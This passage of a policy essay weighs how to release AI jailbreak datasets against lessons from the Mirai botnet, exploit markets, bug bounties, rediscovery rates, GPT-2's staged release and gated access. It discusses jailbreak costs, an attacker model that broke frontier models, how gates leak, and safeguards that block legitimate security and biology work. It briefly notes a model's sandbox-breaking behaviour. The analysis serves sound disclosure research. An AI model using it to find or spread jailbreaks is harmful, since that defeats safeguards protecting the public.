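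Copying the code was enough to build a powerful botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Antonakakis and colleagues compared the botnets' sizes using one large American internet provider's records of how often devices looked up each botnet's control servers. The botnet with the highest peak, slightly above the original's, was a copy whose operator showed no sign of having developed the program further. In October it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Another operator kept adding passwords to the list, but that botnet ranked only 19th of the 33.

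The release increased the number of botnets far more than the number of infected devices. The total number of infected devices stayed in roughly the same range until late November, when one version began using a flaw in home routers and briefly raised the total to 600,000. By the end of February it had fallen to about 100,000. The operators mostly competed for the same cameras and recorders, and Mirai removed rival malware from any device it infected. More people could launch attacks, but many of them had smaller botnets than the original.

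Defenders also benefited from the release. Antonakakis and colleagues based much of their method for tracking Mirai on the published code. Akamai had already worked out from captured samples how the infected devices communicated with their controllers, so the researchers could probably have managed without the published code, though less easily.

### How many of the operators were new

Antonakakis and colleagues acknowledge that the 33 groups of servers may not represent 33 people. Several groups attacked the same victims, so one person may have run more than one group. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Fortinet later concluded that four botnets of the Mirai family (Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni) had the same author.

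The operators were not necessarily all beginners. According to *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018), source code for similar malware had leaked several times before, including that of Mirai's predecessor Bashlite in 2014. Anyone who wanted a free botnet program could already find one. Mirai searched faster and had many more passwords, so some of its users may have switched from an older program. Every group also included web domains that had been active well before they controlled a botnet. Some operators may have already had infrastructure, though others had only bought expired domains.

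Even so, the release very likely brought in some new attackers. One botnet became dozens within five months, at least one of the largest needed no programming, and operators fought over devices, which suggests they were separate people. Joven also counted 13,281 pieces of malware for connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018, with Mirai's share rising from about 3% to 31%. Malware counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers, but the growth suggests that people kept using the code long after its author's arrest. Mirai is the strongest case in computer security so far of a free release that brought in new attackers.

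### Why Mirai spread and the free Blackhole did not

Mirai's release gave users more than Blackhole's did. Mirai's code covered the whole operation, from finding and infecting devices to controlling them and choosing a type of attack. Users needed a server and some ability to set it up, but they didn't have to find victims or supply malware. Someone who downloaded Blackhole had to remove the protection on its code and then do both.

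Mirai's targets also stayed vulnerable. Joven describes connected devices as rarely monitored and "almost never patched", and many owners don't know that their camera has a password. When the November version spread through home routers, however, Deutsche Telekom was able to update its customers' routers automatically, and the newly affected European networks had dropped back down the rankings by 10 December. The older infections in cameras and recorders lasted longer, and much of their decline came from a few networks whose operators had apparently stepped in.

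Finally, Mirai's users had a way to make money. Booter services already sold denial-of-service attacks, often to people who wanted to knock rivals out of an online game. Many of Mirai's targets were servers for games such as Minecraft and RuneScape, and Antonakakis and colleagues thought the mix of victims resembled a booter's. They did not see the payments, so it isn't clear how many operators were attacking for customers rather than for their own reasons.

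### Whether a file of jailbreaks meets the same conditions

| | Free Blackhole copy | Mirai source code | File of stored jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user still needed | A way past the lock, victims, malware | A server and some technical ability | Access to a model and a use for the answer |
| How quickly targets became safe | Over years, as people updated software | Slowly, except where a company could update devices itself | At once if a hosted model's operator finds a good fix, perhaps never for a downloaded copy |
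| What the user could sell | Infected computers or stolen data | Denial-of-service attacks | Forbidden answers, or access to a model that gives them |

How complete a jailbreak is depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is abusive messages or a convincing phishing email, the model's answer is nearly the finished product, so a stored jailbreak is almost as complete as Mirai was. Breaking into a company or making a weapon takes much more work beyond getting the answer, so the jailbreak is more like a single exploit without the rest of the kit. FlowGPT's malicious chatbots needed only a question from the user, and their heavy use suggests that completeness matters to users of AI models too.

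Leading hosted models resemble Deutsche Telekom's routers more than the cameras in how quickly they are fixed. Small businesses that run chatbots on open-weight models may be more like the camera owners, especially if nobody there is responsible for replacing the model after a jailbreak for it comes out. A collection of jailbreaks for one widely used open-weight model could therefore keep working against many of these businesses for months or years, though an attacker who only wanted the answers could get them from a downloaded copy.

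Jailbreaks most clearly meet the condition of demand, because criminals already pay for access to models that will answer them. But a seller needs a product that keeps working. Blackhole's customers left within days of losing their daily updates, and someone selling answers from a hosted model would face the same problem whenever the operator blocked the stored prompts. A research archive has no one to replace blocked prompts. A release that also included software for opening accounts, testing which prompts still worked and generating new ones would be much more like Mirai, even if it contained far fewer jailbreaks.

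## Markets for vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

Prices also help show whether cost keeps people from attacking. If a working attack sells for thousands of dollars, a free one could bring in people who couldn't have paid, but a price of a few dollars can't have stopped many people.

The price of an attack depends on more than how hard the attack is to make. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied exploits for zero-day flaws, which have no public fix. Once developers had found a suitable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart concluded that the price comes mostly from demand and short supply, and relatively little from labour.

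### Prices on a Russian criminal market

Ordinary criminals can buy much cheaper exploits for flaws that are already public. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) reports prices from the Russian criminal market mentioned earlier. The market's administrators checked that applicants were already active on related hacking forums, and Allodi needed about six months to build a credible identity. Members could read old advertisements and discussions, so the data run from July 2010 to April 2017.

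Allodi excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or labelled as cheats. That left 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. Twenty-two sellers offered these exploits in 38 packages.

| What the seller offered | Packages | Lowest price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone exploits | 26 | $100 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Malware with exploits built in | 6 | $420 | $1,250 | $4,000 |
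| Exploit kits, three weeks' rental | 6 | $150 | $400 | $2,000 |

Kit rental became cheaper over the period, while malware packages became more expensive. Standalone exploits also seemed to rise in price, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Allodi's broader conclusion that exploit prices were rising is therefore based largely on six malware packages.

Some standalone exploits kept their price for a long time. In Allodi's regression, an exploit that was twice as old cost about 5% less if it targeted Microsoft software and about the same if it targeted Adobe software. For Oracle's Java, it cost about 60% less, though that estimate comes from just five exploits. A working exploit could evidently keep some of its value for months after the flaw became public.

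One seller asked $3,000 for an exploit for a Windows flaw, but the forum's administrators blocked the sale. Code that could crash a vulnerable machine was already public, and the administrators expected the full exploit to be published soon.

### Cheap exploits and mass attacks

Allodi then used Symantec's records to check which exploits attackers had used on a large scale. The comparison covered 78 exploits that had been on the market for at least a year, and 66 of them targeted flaws on which Symantec had seen mass attacks. After adjusting for the severity of the flaw, twice as many replies to an advertisement was associated with roughly double the odds of mass attacks. Twice the price was associated with roughly half the odds.

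The effect is smaller than it sounds, because 66 of the 78 exploits were for flaws that attackers used in mass attacks. At those odds, halving the price would raise the chance of mass attacks from about 85% to 92%. Only 12 exploits were for flaws that had escaped mass attack, so a few different cases could have changed the result considerably. Symantec's records also show which flaw was attacked but not who sold the exploit, so some attackers may have got their exploits elsewhere. Forum members may have discussed certain exploits more because those exploits already worked well, and Allodi claims only a correlation.

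The regression can't predict what happens when the price falls to zero, because it uses the logarithm of the price and the predicted odds grow without limit as the price approaches zero. The entry model is more helpful here. For someone who would buy an attack instead of making one, the price replaces c + m, the computing and effort needed to find one.

An attacker who expects to make $1,000 after all other costs would lose money on a $3,000 exploit but profit from a $400 kit, so they could attack before anyone published a free exploit. Free publication adds only attackers who expect to make less than the price of the cheapest adequate substitute. On this market, that price was often a few hundred dollars, and the kit included hosting, which a free exploit lacks. A high price for one exploit is therefore weak evidence that a free copy would bring in many attackers. It is better evidence if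 nothing cheaper does the same job.

### Paying researchers to report flaws

Companies also legally buy information about flaws. In bug bounty programmes, firms and governments pay individuals to report flaws in their systems. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) describes these programmes as a response to the high cost of security expertise. Intermediaries such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative pay researchers for flaws in other companies' products.

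It wasn't obvious that these intermediaries would reduce attacks. They have a commercial reason to leak what they buy, since a leak makes their protection more valuable to customers. Even without a deliberate leak, attackers can work out the flaw by studying the detection rules that customers receive.

Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, tested this with intrusion alerts from 2006 and 2007, apparently the same ones that Mitra and Ransbotham later used to study full disclosure. Flaws that came through paid programmes were as likely as others to be exploited eventually, but they were less likely to be exploited in the first week after disclosure and produced fewer alerts in total. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, report the same pattern. In their final version, published in 2012, they also reported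 a lower risk of exploitation, so the finding on risk is less stable than those on timing and volume.

Paid programmes may have delayed attacks for reasons largely unrelated to payment. The comparison group was all flaws disclosed in other ways, presumably including many that researchers published without warning the vendor. Unpaid researchers might have achieved much the same delay by giving defenders time to prepare. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that leaks would outweigh the benefits, at least in those two years.

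### Whether someone else would have found the flaw

Withholding an attack protects people only until someone else finds it. Security researchers call the chance of a second, independent discovery the rediscovery rate or collision rate. Secrecy achieves little when this rate is high, because attackers will soon know about the flaw anyway, but publishing a flaw when the rate is low gives them access they probably wouldn't otherwise have had.

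Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, estimated this rate from a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and over half were still unknown to the public. They divided the period into intervals and, at the end of each, removed the flaws that had become public. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the collection in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

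*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher figure for rediscovery, based on 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source projects. It counts a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

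These figures are from a corrected version. The original counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had filed, and removing such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

Much of the difference from RAND's estimate comes from what each team counted. RAND's collection contained exploits chosen for use in operations, and its owners may have looked in places that public researchers didn't. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the developer. Many people were searching the same programs, sometimes with the same tools, so they were more likely to find the same flaws.

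Both estimates are probably too low. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the fix became public, and one person connected with OpenSSL said that might take only a week. Records were also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly objects that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which isn't quite what most concerns its critics.

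RAND's own data also contain signs of a higher rate, so the two teams may disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery and estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before an outsider finds the flaw. On that assumption, outsiders would find 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of the flaws in the first year. That is more than twice RAND's headline rate and close to the 12.7% from *Taking Stock*. The gap between RAND's two figures may arise because the survival estimate used a smaller set of 127 exploits and the headline rate is a median of yearly rates that varied widely.

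### How rediscovery and repair interact

The rediscovery rate matters much less if a fix is coming soon. Suppose a researcher has told the vendor about a flaw and is deciding whether to publish it at once. Other people find such flaws at a steady rate of h per year, and the vendor fixes them at a rate of f per year. Publishing gives attackers access until someone else would have found the flaw or the fix arrives, whichever comes first, which is 1/(h + f) years on average.

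| Chance of rediscovery within a year | No fix ever | Fix takes a month on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND) | About 17 years | About 30 days |
| 21.9% (Android) | About 4 years | About 30 days |

These illustrations are rough because they assume a steady rate of rediscovery, while more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But the columns differ so much that the dispute about rediscovery doesn't matter to a researcher with a responsive vendor, only to someone holding an attack on devices that nobody updates.

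It isn't clear what should count as rediscovering a jailbreak. An attacker needs only a string that makes the model answer, so the relevant chance is that they would have found any working jailbreak. That chance depends heavily on the model and the attacker's skill. Counting only identical strings would put the rate close to zero, because two gradient searches will almost never produce the same one.

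Ablon and Bogart similarly suggest that software may have so many flaws that few people find the same one, in which case fixing one gives users only modest protection. If jailbreaks are also abundant, the case for withholding one is weaker, since a skilled attacker could find another, though a novice might still be unable to find any.

Publishing an attack should matter more when the target is better defended. Herr and colleagues describe a simulation by the bounty company HackerOne and academic researchers in which the rediscovery rate for vulnerabilities was 9% in immature software and below 1% in well-tested software. If the same pattern holds for AI models, published jailbreaks for the best-protected models are the least likely to duplicate ones attackers already have.

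### What companies have paid for jailbreaks

AI developers now offer bounties too. For about a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a Claude model guarded by its Constitutional Classifiers to answer eight forbidden questions. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and they received $55,000 in total.

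Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

In 2025, the price of a new universal jailbreak for a well-defended model was therefore roughly $20,000 to $25,000. A full GCG search against a small, undefended model costs at most a couple of dollars per request, so the bounty would have paid for more than 10,000 such searches. The gap is mostly due to the difference between the targets. FAR.AI's 2026 estimate of at least about $14,000 for the two hardest models it tested is much closer to the bounties, though it concerns newer models and uses a different definition of success.

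Anthropic's prize money also understates the work behind the result. The $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour over all 3,700 hours, which is low pay for skilled security work. At $50 an hour, the same work would have cost $185,000. But much of that effort was duplicated, and many people probably took part out of curiosity.

The contest also gives a rough idea of how quickly rediscovery happens. Four people found some way past the same defences within about a week, so withholding one winner's method would not have kept skilled and motivated people out for long if Anthropic had left the system unchanged. The other 335 didn't get through all eight questions, but many of them presumably could have with a copy of a winning prompt.

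### What a bounty price measures

A company sets a bounty according to how much it fears misuse and how many testers it hopes to attract. Researchers decide whether to accept by comparing the bounty with other legal options, such as a salary, a publication or a different contest. The amount therefore doesn't show what criminals would pay for the same attack. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that price alone doesn't control the market for software flaws, and notes that people once traded them for thanks and T-shirts.

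Criminal buyers may pay more than vendors. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers of software flaws will almost always outbid the vendor. Allodi found a median price of about $2,000 for an exploit on the Russian market, while most of Google's rewards for Chrome flaws were $1,000 or less. But these prices are for different products, because Google was buying reports of unknown flaws and the criminals were mostly buying working code for known ones. A criminal seller can also sell the same exploit to several buyers, whereas a bounty normally pays once.

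Criminal prices for jailbreaks could just as easily be lower than bounties. The underground chatbot services described earlier mostly cost less than $200 a month, and customers who want phishing emails have no use for a $20,000 jailbreak that unlocks answers about chemical weapons. A few buyers might pay far more than any bounty for those answers, but they are unlikely to advertise for them on a forum.

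The objection is right that a bounty hardly measures B, the attacker's gain. A bounty is more informative about c + m, the cost of finding the attack. If $20,000 attracts hundreds of people and only one finds a universal jailbreak, such attacks are scarce and hard to make. If dozens succeed within an hour, the attacks are easy to make, whatever the size of the bounty.

### What free publication does to sellers

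Publication usually destroys an attack's resale value, as happened to the seller of the Windows exploit. Criminals who hold a private copy lose their exclusive product, and the operator may block the attack. A researcher who was about to report the same attack for a bounty also loses the reward. Herr and colleagues note that few people report a flaw once it is public, because another report adds little.

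Researchers can't always both publish an attack and sell it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covered the prompts, so entrants had to give up a publication they might have wanted for their careers. University researchers may value the paper more than an uncertain share of a prize, especially when only the first success earns the full amount. If a bounty allowed publication after a fix, researchers wouldn't have to choose, and other developers could learn from the attack.

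Free archives could also push researchers towards more useful work. If a company pays only for attacks it hasn't seen, a public collection shows entrants which attacks will no longer earn money. It also gives beginners examples to learn from, which may bring more people into the contests. The risk is that some of those beginners will sell what they find to other buyers.

Publishing a search tool has a different effect from publishing its results. Herr and colleagues point out that when a testing tool is widely available, different people are more likely to find the same flaw. HackerOne argues that paying for better discovery tools is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' private stock of zero-day flaws, because defenders find and fix more of the same ones. A good jailbreak search tool might similarly deplete attackers' private jailbreaks for a hosted model if the operator runs it first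 and fixes what it finds. If attackers get the tool first, or the operator can't make lasting fixes, it only makes new jailbreaks easier for everyone to find.

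## Staged and gated release of attack data

Gated and staged release are two options between publishing new attacks for everyone and showing them only to the developer. Gated release means giving the attack data only to people who meet a condition. Staged release means publishing parts of it over time and checking the effects between steps. AI researchers have tried both since at least 2019, hoping to help defenders while blocking or at least slowing attackers.

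### From open download to private testing

HarmBench's archive is an open download. Researchers lose no time getting it, and neither do attackers.

The lightest gate is an agreement that users accept on screen. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, hosts a small collection of finished attacks made with GCG, PAIR and two other methods. To get the files, users must log in, share their contact details and agree not to run experiments that harm human subjects. The last condition reads like a rule for medical studies and doesn't clearly forbid using the prompts to get a phishing email out of a chatbot. In the entry model, anyone who accepts the agreement still saves all of c and m. The agreement raises k slightly because users are asked to identify themselves, but they can avoid doing so by using a throwaway email address.

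Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask people who want the 200 harmful questions and scoring guidelines in *GuidedBench* to describe briefly how they plan to use them. The guidelines are probably more sensitive than the questions because they list what a successful answer should contain. Yet the dataset's licence allows anyone who has the file to repost it publicly, provided they credit its source.

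*JBRL robustness eval* restricts access to "authorized defensive-security research", without specifying who authorises it. It covers 179 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes the answers that successful jailbreaks produced. Someone who obtains those answers doesn't need a jailbreak. JBRL had 10 downloads in a month and GuidedBench had 17, so their owners could easily read every request, but a popular dataset would need staff to do that.

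Owiredu-Ashley (2026) left the attack prompts out of the March 2026 release of *ADVERSA* and offered them to researchers on request. In the study, an attacker model tried to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. Owiredu-Ashley did not tell the developers beforehand because the prompts relied on well-known pretexts, such as academic research, but withheld the exact wording because it could still help attackers.

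However, the paper lists the attacker model among its releases, so anyone able to run the model can produce similar prompts. The promised data also includes conversation logs that record each prompt next to the reply, so the prompts stay private only if someone removes them from every log before release.

Researchers who take any of these routes can also notify developers. Before publishing their universal prompt in August 2025, Guo and colleagues sent it to the developers of the models they had tested. They warned readers that some of their examples might no longer work. They thought companies could easily block that one prompt but would struggle to block its countless variants. They also notified the developers of open-weight models, though that could only help future versions.

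Wang, Li and colleagues notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, about five months before publishing *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026). They released a library of attack templates with the harmful requests removed, and put the models' answers in a password-protected archive for reviewers. Restricting access to the answers makes sense, but removing the requests achieves much less, because the template is the part that takes skill to write, and an attacker can add a request in one sentence.

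The most restrictive option is a private test set. MLCommons, the industry group behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, keeps some of the prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark hidden and scores companies' models on them. The hidden prompts are mostly plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, but the same arrangement could work for either. The prompts can still leak during testing, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record them. An attacker could submit a model just to collect the prompts. Running every model on the tester's own computers would prevent this, but few companies would hand over the weights of their best model.

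| Route | Whom it stops | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nobody | None | Attackers get the file on the first day |
| Click-through agreement | People unwilling to leave contact details | A minute and some privacy | Users give false details or ignore the terms |
| Stated purpose and access conditions | People without a plausible reason, if somebody reads the requests | A wait and possibly a refusal | Applicants lie, or an approved user reposts the file |
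| Prompts on request | Strangers the researcher doesn't trust | A longer wait, perhaps with no reply | Attackers make similar prompts with the published method |
| Notice to developers | Everyone until publication, then people who can only paste | Weeks or months of delay | Developers block only the exact prompts, or can't fix the weakness |
| Private test set | Anyone who wants the prompts themselves | No chance to inspect the prompts or train on them | The operator of a tested model records the prompts |

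### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known staged release in AI was of a model rather than attack data. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

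Between these steps, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave several outside research groups early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small last increase was a good reason to expect little extra harm from the final release. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

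By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because a convincing fake review looks like a real one and OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes criticism of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University published their own replica of GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that researchers often delay publishing software flaws by only about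 a month.

OpenAI called the release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. But fake news, like forged video, had no patch to wait for. Defenders could use the nine months to build detectors and study the problem, which was useful work with no obvious end date.

A staged release of jailbreaks could have a clearer purpose because operators can change hosted models between steps. A researcher could first publish only success rates, then a small sample of prompts, then the rest. After the sample came out, operators could search their logs for those exact prompts and check whether the people using them had any record of earlier attacks. That would provide some of the missing evidence about newcomers. But if all the prompts share one trick, attackers may learn nearly as much from a sample of ten as from the full thousand.

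A team at the University of Washington built Grover, another language model from 2019, to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They published the code at once, but for several months they gave the larger versions only to researchers who emailed them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the team used its detector to discard the articles it flagged, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could have done the same. Publishing a new jailbreak filter alongside an attack dataset may similarly let attackers test which attacks get past the filter.

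### Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, a policy it adopted in April 2021 to give users time to install the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details at once, unless it has granted a short extension. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

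For example, suppose Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March. If the vendor fixes it on 1 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 1 May. If there is still no fix on 30 May, Project Zero publishes them that day. The deadline gives the vendor a strong reason to act, and the extra month after a fix means attackers don't learn the details on the day the patch appears. That delay matters if working code helps attackers move sooner, and figures from Kenna and Cyentia are tentative evidence that it does.

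Part of this policy carries over well to jailbreaks. A known deadline stops a developer from keeping a researcher quiet forever and gives the researcher a date to publish. For a hosted model, the researcher could use the 30 days to test the fix against reworded attacks. Businesses that run open-weight models would still need those 30 days to update.

A 90-day disclosure deadline works poorly when nobody knows how to make a lasting fix. A software vendor can usually repair a flaw if it tries hard enough, so the threat of publication is useful pressure. If an AI developer has tried for 90 days and reworded attacks still succeed, publishing the prompts punishes it for not making a fix it doesn't yet know how to make, and most of the people harmed by the misuse are outside the company. The deadline is also harder to apply when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because one company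 may be ready in a week while another needs months.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, has had to decide whether to remove attack code after publication. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. Eight days later, security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that exploited some of these flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours.

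Some researchers accused Microsoft of protecting its own product and pointed out that a patch was already available. Others replied that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Both sides had their facts right, but they disagreed about whether publication should wait only until a fix exists or until people have installed it. That distinction matters much less for a hosted model.

In June 2021, after asking its users for comments, GitHub adopted a policy that expressly permits exploit code and other security material with both good and bad uses. GitHub reserves the right to intervene when an ongoing attack uses the site to deliver exploits or malware. It normally does so by requiring people to log in to see the material, and removes it only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

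Under a strict reading, that exception would seldom apply to jailbreaks. An attacker downloads a list of prompts once and pastes them into a chatbot somewhere else, so GitHub isn't delivering the attack. The policy therefore leaves decisions about most attack datasets to the people who post them. A login requirement added later also wouldn't affect copies people had already made.

### Gating the model itself

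AI companies also restrict access to their most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

This arrangement makes jailbreaks for Fable more valuable. If a published prompt got past all of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, anyone could use it to get roughly the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

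Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and sets out three tiers of access for security professionals. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks. Individuals can apply for the defensive-work tier, but only organisations can get the penetration-testing tier. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data.

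Safeguards also inconvenience some ordinary users. Anthropic warned in June that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The rate may be much higher for biologists and security staff, whose daily work resembles what the filters are meant to catch. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

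A company can keep adjusting this kind of gate by loosening a filter that frustrates biologists, tightening one that fails, or cutting off a customer who misuses the model. Someone who has given away a file of attacks can't make such changes, so choosing who receives it matters more.

### Objections to gates

One approved user can permanently defeat gated access by reposting the file. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 people but only 37% for 100. Gated access for hundreds of people therefore probably won't keep the file private for years. But if the risk is spread evenly over the year, 100 people have a 92% chance of keeping it private for the first month, which may be enough if the operator can fix the weakness in that time. The owner can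 also give each person a slightly different copy, which makes leaks traceable and gives people more reason to be careful.

Gates also favour people with the right connections. A dataset's owner is more likely to answer an email from a researcher at a famous university than one from a student in a country the owner knows little about. Owiredu-Ashley, who worked independently, might not have met a condition that required a university or company affiliation. Anthropic's rule that only organisations may apply for penetration-testing access has the same drawback. Gates would be fairer if owners published their conditions, accepted evidence such as earlier work in place of an affiliation, and promised an answer by a certain date. It would also help if someone other than the owner made the decision, since an owner may be reluctant to help a critic.

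Restricting access to attack data also makes results harder to check, which was a large part of JailbreakBench's argument for openness. *ADVERSA* reports one conversation for each combination of model and request, so a reader might wonder whether the same prompts would succeed again. Without the prompts, the reader has to ask for them or take the result on trust. Researchers can partly fix this by publishing a hash of the file, which proves later that nobody has changed it, and letting an independent group rerun the experiment. This takes the researchers more work and is still worse than open data, because two or three checkers will miss mistakes that a hundred readers might find.

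Finally, withholding the results achieves little if the search is cheap and the method is public. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker model in about 10 hours on one A100, which would cost roughly $11 to $50 at the rental prices given earlier. The whole experiment then took 65 minutes on four processors more powerful than the A100. Anyone with the skill to run it could have similar prompts the same day. Publishing the prompts would still save time for people who have neither that skill nor an AI agent to do the work.

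I find this last objection convincing for cheap attacks, but much less so for an attack that cost $14,000 to find. For cheap attacks, the sensible choices are to gate the tool as well or to release both. The objection also doesn't show that a researcher should publish because another team soon will. If every team published for that reason, nobody would hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse and suggest asking instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

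### Choosing a route for a dataset

The owner should start by running the attacks on current models, then rewording and retrying the ones that fail. If almost none work, most of the reasons to restrict access disappear, though a later model could be more vulnerable. This test usually takes much less work than finding the attacks did.

If some of the attacks do work, the next question is whether anyone can fix the weakness. Fixes for hosted models can be quick. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that it had returned with a new filter. In over 99% of cases, the filter blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. A fix like that is a good reason to delay publication for a few weeks. If no fix is expected, the delay has no clear end date, and the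 owner needs another basis for deciding whether to publish.

That reason should mostly be severity, the worst thing the attacks could realistically unlock. Researchers can publish a prompt that only produces insults even if it still works, but they shouldn't publish one that reliably gets help with a chemical weapon, however long the developer has had to respond. As with JailbreakBench's templates, the requests stored in the dataset are a poor guide to severity.

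The owner of attack data should decide separately whether to release the harmful answers, because accurate instructions stay accurate even after every operator has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. Most researchers who want to test a model or a defence don't need another model's answers, and those who study judges could get them under stricter conditions. The owner can therefore nearly always leave the answers out of a general release.

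The cost of recreating the dataset is harder to use, because a high cost is a reason both to release the data and to restrict it. Releasing an expensive dataset saves honest researchers a lot of money but may also give attackers something they couldn't afford, while releasing a cheap one matters little to either group. Cost is best used to decide how much effort to put into restricting access, once the owner knows that the attacks work and what they let an attacker do.

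Here are two invented datasets that differ on all of these points.

| Feature | Old suffixes | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 4,000 GCG suffixes from 2024 | 40 general prompts found last month |
| Success on current models | Two suffixes work on one hosted model | 60–80% on three hosted models and one open-weight model |
| Possible fix | A filter that recognises strange strings | Filters stop the exact prompts, but a third of reworded versions still work |
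| Severity | Insults and simple scams | Detailed help with chemical weapons |
| Harmful answers included | No | Yes |
| Cost to recreate | About $1,400–6,700 in processor time | At least $14,000 for each prompt |

The old suffixes should be openly downloadable. The owner could remove the two that still work, send them to the operator and publish them after a fix. Restricting access to the other 3,998 would inconvenience every researcher who wanted to compare results and protect almost nobody. The owner should state which models the suffixes came from and when, so that nobody mistakes a defence's high score against them for evidence that it is strong.

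For the fresh attacks, the owner should contact all four developers, claim any bounty that allows later publication, and delete the answers from every copy shared externally. The paper can report success rates and describe the weakness in general terms. Outside groups that want to test a model or a defence can send it to the owner for scoring. Established testers who need the prompts could receive individually marked copies, preferably ten people rather than a hundred.

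A 90-day deadline would be a mistake here, because a third of the reworded prompts still work and the possible harm is extreme. The owner could instead agree to repeat the tests every three months and publish the results, to keep some pressure on the developers.

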